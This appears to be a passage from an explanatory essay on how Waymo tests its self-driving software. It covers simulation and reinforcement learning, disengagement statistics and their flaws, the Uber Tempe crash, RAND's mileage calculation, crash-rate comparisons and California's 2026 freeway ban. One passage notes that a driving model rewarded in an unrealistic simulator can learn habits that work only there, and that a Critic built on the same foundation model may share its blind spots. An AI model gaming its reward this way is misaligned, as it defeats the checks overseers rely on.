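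The company's examples include a tornado and an elephant. When Madrigal asked in 2017 about oil slicks and blown tyres, Dolgov questioned how far it was worth improving the simulator's realism and suggested that physical tests might be more worthwhile for some of those problems. Generated scenes have made rare events much easier to try, but there may be no real recordings to check them against. A tester would most need to know whether Waymo's perception software makes the same mistakes on generated data as on real data, and Waymo's announcement does not show this. Sensor simulation has not replaced the simpler kind. In December 2025, Waymo described combining the two, with smaller models to keep large-scale simulation affordable.

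### From fixing code to training a model

Much of the work Madrigal watched was engineers finding faults and rewriting software, although his title refers to "training" cars. In one example, a car had stopped in the middle of a left turn as a bicycle approached. Engineers studied the failure, changed how the software yielded, and ran the encounter again in simulation. The simulated car continued through the junction, while a dashed box on the screen marked where the real one had stopped. Waymo did use machine learning in 2017, including to recognise emergency vehicles, but driving virtual miles did not automatically improve the software.

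Waymo now trains its driving model directly in simulation using reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and receives rewards or penalties for the results. Another model, the Critic, evaluates the driving. It also searches records of real trips for poor driving, and Waymo creates better alternatives to use as training examples. Engineers are still needed, but they no longer have to write each correction by hand.

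This makes the simulator's accuracy more important than it was in Carcraft's early days. A model that earns rewards in an unrealistic world can learn habits that work only there. The driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the Waymo Foundation Model, so they could all miss the same problems, although Waymo presents the Critic as a safeguard against the driving model "grading its own homework". The separate safety check on the car provides some protection against such shared errors, and real driving provides more. In its August 2026 account of its AI lessons, Waymo acknowledged that driving with nobody at the wheel reveals situations that simulations "might unconsciously smooth over".

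## How the cars were supervised and their safety measured

When Madrigal rode in a minivan at Castle, Brandon Cain sat in the driver's seat, ready to take the wheel, while a colleague followed the software on a laptop. Cain told Madrigal he was trying to "get in sync with the car". He adjusted to the weight of the people on board, and after many hours of driving he could feel through the seat what the car was about to do.

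It matters that safety drivers anticipate problems, because they need time to take control. In its 2016 filing to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), Waymo reported that drivers took control an average of 0.90 seconds after the car alerted them to a fault. In that time, a car travels about 10 metres at 25 mph and about 18 metres at 45 mph.

Safety drivers also helped decide what to test. Villegas had spent many hours on Highways 101 and 280, between San Francisco and Mountain View, before she began staging situations that she thought would challenge the software. Madrigal concluded from people like her and Cain that data and engineering were not enough, and that people also had to learn to understand the world as the cars did. His conclusion is plausible for choosing tests, because fuzzing varies only what someone has thought to include. But he had no comparison between tests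 based on drivers' intuition and tests based on, say, crash records, so he could not tell how much the intuition contributed.

### Checking the evidence that the method worked

Madrigal's evidence that Waymo's whole method worked was a fall in disengagements. A disengagement occurs when the automated system switches off and a person takes over during a test drive. He correctly reported 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles from December 2015 to November 2016, or 0.20 per 1,000 miles.

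His figures for the previous period are inconsistent. He gave 272 disengagements in 424,331 miles, a rate of 0.80 per 1,000 miles and an average of one every 890 miles. But 272 disengagements over that distance would be 0.64 per 1,000 miles, or one every 1,560 miles. Google had reported 341 disengagements, which gives 0.80 per 1,000 miles, or one every 1,244 miles.

The missing 69 events were almost certainly takeovers initiated by the drivers. Waymo's filing divides disengagements into two categories, and 272 matches the rate for faults the car detected in itself. The two categories also changed by very different amounts.

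| Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Previous period | 2016 period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults the car detected in itself | 0.64 | 0.07 | −89% |
| Takeovers the driver made for safety | 0.16 | 0.13 | −19% |
| All reportable events | 0.80 | 0.20 | −75% |

About 95% of the improvement therefore came from faults the car detected in itself, such as broken wires, odd readings from the sensors that track position and acceleration, and problems in monitoring the steering or brakes. Fixing these faults makes a car safer, but practising roundabouts in Carcraft is unlikely to have fixed them. Castle and Carcraft were meant to improve the car's behaviour in traffic, and the takeovers most relevant to that fell by only 19% per mile. This is much weaker support for Madrigal's argument than the overall drop of 75%.

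Madrigal also overstated Waymo's lead in road testing. He wrote that it had driven "three orders of magnitude" more miles than anyone else, or about a thousand times as many. Two paragraphs later he put all its competitors in California at about 20,000 miles combined, which makes Waymo's total about 32 times theirs. Davies (2017), in *The Numbers Don’t Lie*, reported almost 10,000 miles for General Motors' Cruise, so Waymo had driven roughly 65 times as far. Waymo still had a very large lead, with over 95% of California's self-driving miles in 2016, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*.

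The outside experts in the article endorsed simulation as a method more than they endorsed Carcraft's results. Huei Peng thought any successful system would need more than 99% simulation, plus some structured testing and road driving. He had a stake in this view, since he and a graduate student had proposed a similar way to speed up testing by cutting out the boring miles. Chris Dixon had a financial interest in simulation through his firm. Sunil Chintakindi, head of innovation at the insurer Allstate, said he would not talk to anyone who thought advanced automation was possible without robust simulation. None offered evidence that Carcraft's results matched what happened on the road.

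Peng and Chris Gerdes gave substantive reasons not to treat Waymo as the obvious leader. Peng said that the big carmakers had a different goal, to reduce crashes across millions of affordable cars. A company selling a $40,000 car could not put a $70,000 laser on its roof. Gerdes no longer thought Waymo's simulation was unique. He pointed to Tesla's data from customers' cars, where Tesla could run new software without letting the software control the vehicle.

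### Why California dropped disengagement reports

A disengagement count depends heavily on what a company chooses to count. Waymo's cars switched out of automated mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons that it did not have to report. Waymo decided which driver takeovers mattered for safety partly by replaying them in its simulator. Madrigal used the resulting figures to show that simulation worked, so his evidence depended partly on the simulator being right.

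The count can also make a cautious company look worse. Waymo told its drivers to take over whenever they had any doubt, and said that it was not trying to minimise disengagements. A company that told its drivers to wait longer would report fewer disengagements but might be running a more dangerous test. Comparing companies is even harder. In the first round of reports, according to Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, Bosch had 625 disengagements in 935 miles. That is more than 800 times Google's rate, but it is impossible to tell from the numbers alone whether the cause was poor software, difficult tests or stricter counting.

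California's DMV dropped the requirement for these reports in rules it adopted on 28 April 2026, explaining in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Under the new rules, companies report system failures, hard braking, miles travelled and immobilisations, in which a driverless car gets stuck and needs a person to intervene.

In February 2026 the DMV published its last annual figures under the old rules, covering more than 9 million test miles. Consumer Watchdog used them to criticise Nuro, an Uber partner, whose average distance between disengagements had fallen from 2,044 miles to 646 in a year. The drop could reflect worse software, harder roads or more careful drivers.

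Under the replacement measure, a test driver's takeover counts only if it responds to a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. Companies had argued for this narrower measure to avoid reporting routine events, but it may miss cases in which every component works as designed and the car still makes a bad decision.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Madrigal described such a case in May 2018, in *Uber's Self-Driving Car Didn't Malfunction, It Was Just Bad*. That March, an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel had struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

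According to a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, the car's sensors detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. It did not determine that the car needed to brake hard until 1.3 seconds before the impact. To prevent erratic stops, Uber had disabled emergency braking whenever the software was driving. It relied on the driver to intervene, but the system was not designed to alert the driver.

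The car was travelling at 43 mph and first detected Herzberg from about 115 metres away, which left ample room to stop. At 1.3 seconds before impact it was about 25 metres away, roughly the distance a hard stop needs on a dry road. Uber had in effect made the driver part of the braking system, but the car gave no warning when braking was needed. Madrigal argued that this could happen without any component failing. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state, and two years later the company sold its self-driving unit.

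Google's project had crashes in its early years that the public did not know about. Charles Duhigg reported in The New Yorker in October 2018 that, according to former executives, the project had more than a dozen accidents, at least three of them serious. The early record is hard to check because California did not require companies testing self-driving cars to report crashes until 2014.

### How many miles it takes to prove safety

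*7 Arguments Against the Autonomous-Vehicle Utopia*, Madrigal's December 2018 article, included objections about hacking, slow progress, and the possibility that the cars would work but worsen traffic and emissions. His fourth argument was that nobody could prove the cars were safe. Safety is hard to prove because software trained on data does not follow a list of rules that engineers can check one by one, and because deaths are so rare per mile that even a dangerous car can drive for a long time without killing anyone.

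Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated how long in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a self-driving car had the same death rate, *r*, the probability that it would drive *n* miles without a death is approximately *e*^(−*rn*). For 95% confidence that the car's rate is lower, this probability must fall to 5%:

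*n* = ln(20) / *r* = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

At the rate Waymo was driving in California in 2016, this would have taken more than 430 years. By the same method, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles if there is one death and about 578 million if there are two.

Simulation can provide the miles much faster, but they count only if regulators trust the simulator. The Guardian reported in August 2014 that Google had asked California to accept simulated driving as test evidence, arguing that a simulator could try far more situations than a test track. California still requires real driving. Under its 2026 rules, a company must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and 50,000 more without one before it can apply to run a commercial service with ordinary cars (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize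 Trucks and Transit*, 2026). It must also present a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles and operations are safe. These miles are far too few to show anything about deaths, so much depends on the quality of the safety case.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, just short of RAND's figure of 275 million, which applies to a record with no deaths. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries in its published results and says it has not yet driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths alone. It has also changed its software many times, so the total includes miles driven by different versions.

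### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has strong evidence on injuries, which are much more common than deaths. The company compares its driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas, using the crash reports it must send to the federal government for its own cars and police records for the human drivers.

| Crashes per million miles, to June 2026 | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
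| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo adjusts the human benchmark to give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary from place to place. It also raises the benchmark on the assumption that people do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall to about 2.6 crashes per million miles and Waymo's advantage would shrink, but only to about 74%.

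The benchmark matters more when comparing cities. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco but only 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Its own crash rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. Most of the difference comes from the human rate, which is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

Empty cars could also make the record look better, since nobody inside can be hurt. Waymo answers this well by pointing out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk ones. This is a reasonable way to measure the effect on today's roads, but it does not show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive person.

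In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, separately analyzed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes that a person would probably report to the police, and found 68% fewer of them than for human drivers. It also found 81% fewer injury crashes, a figure very close to Waymo's own. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for people, though the sample was small.

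This supports Waymo's calculations but is not a fully independent check, because both analyses rely on crash reports and mileage that Waymo supplied. IIHS also had to discard about a quarter of the crash reports companies filed, for reasons such as the automation being off. It could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies do not publish their driverless mileage. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the reporting system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

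Fitzgerald (2026), writing for the transport site Streetsblog USA, objected that human driving is too low a standard, because drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers, and that robotaxis add traffic to the roads. This is a fair argument about what cities should invest in, but it does not contradict the finding that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than the cars around them.

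### Remote staff and the freeway ban

People still support Waymo's cars when there is no safety driver. A car in an unusual situation can contact a remote assistant, who gives it information while the software continues to drive, whereas a remote driver would control the car directly. Waymo says an outside audit found that its remote assistance programme follows industry best practice. The company's crash statistics do not separate out the trips that needed help, so they measure the combined safety of the cars and their remote staff.

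California now sets training and licensing standards for remote staff. Another state law requires stronger operator support from 2028 and allows local penalties when a driverless car obstructs emergency workers for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Crash rates had not revealed the problem. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. On Highway 280 in San Francisco, another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Villegas had learned what was difficult for the cars on the same two highways.

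Waymo said that the construction incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and paused its freeway service in other states while it reviewed its performance. The company had now halted freeway rides in California twice in 2026, Potter noted in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The DMV had found that cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective action. That makes the ban easier to justify than it would be after a single mistake, since a car among road workers can be dangerous even if it hits nobody.

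Waymo's 82% figure does not measure the problem that concerns the DMV. The company's human benchmark excludes freeways because its cars have driven relatively few miles on them, and a car that enters a closure without hitting anything does not add to the crash rate. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reported that the freeway restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, while its cars continue to carry passengers on city streets.
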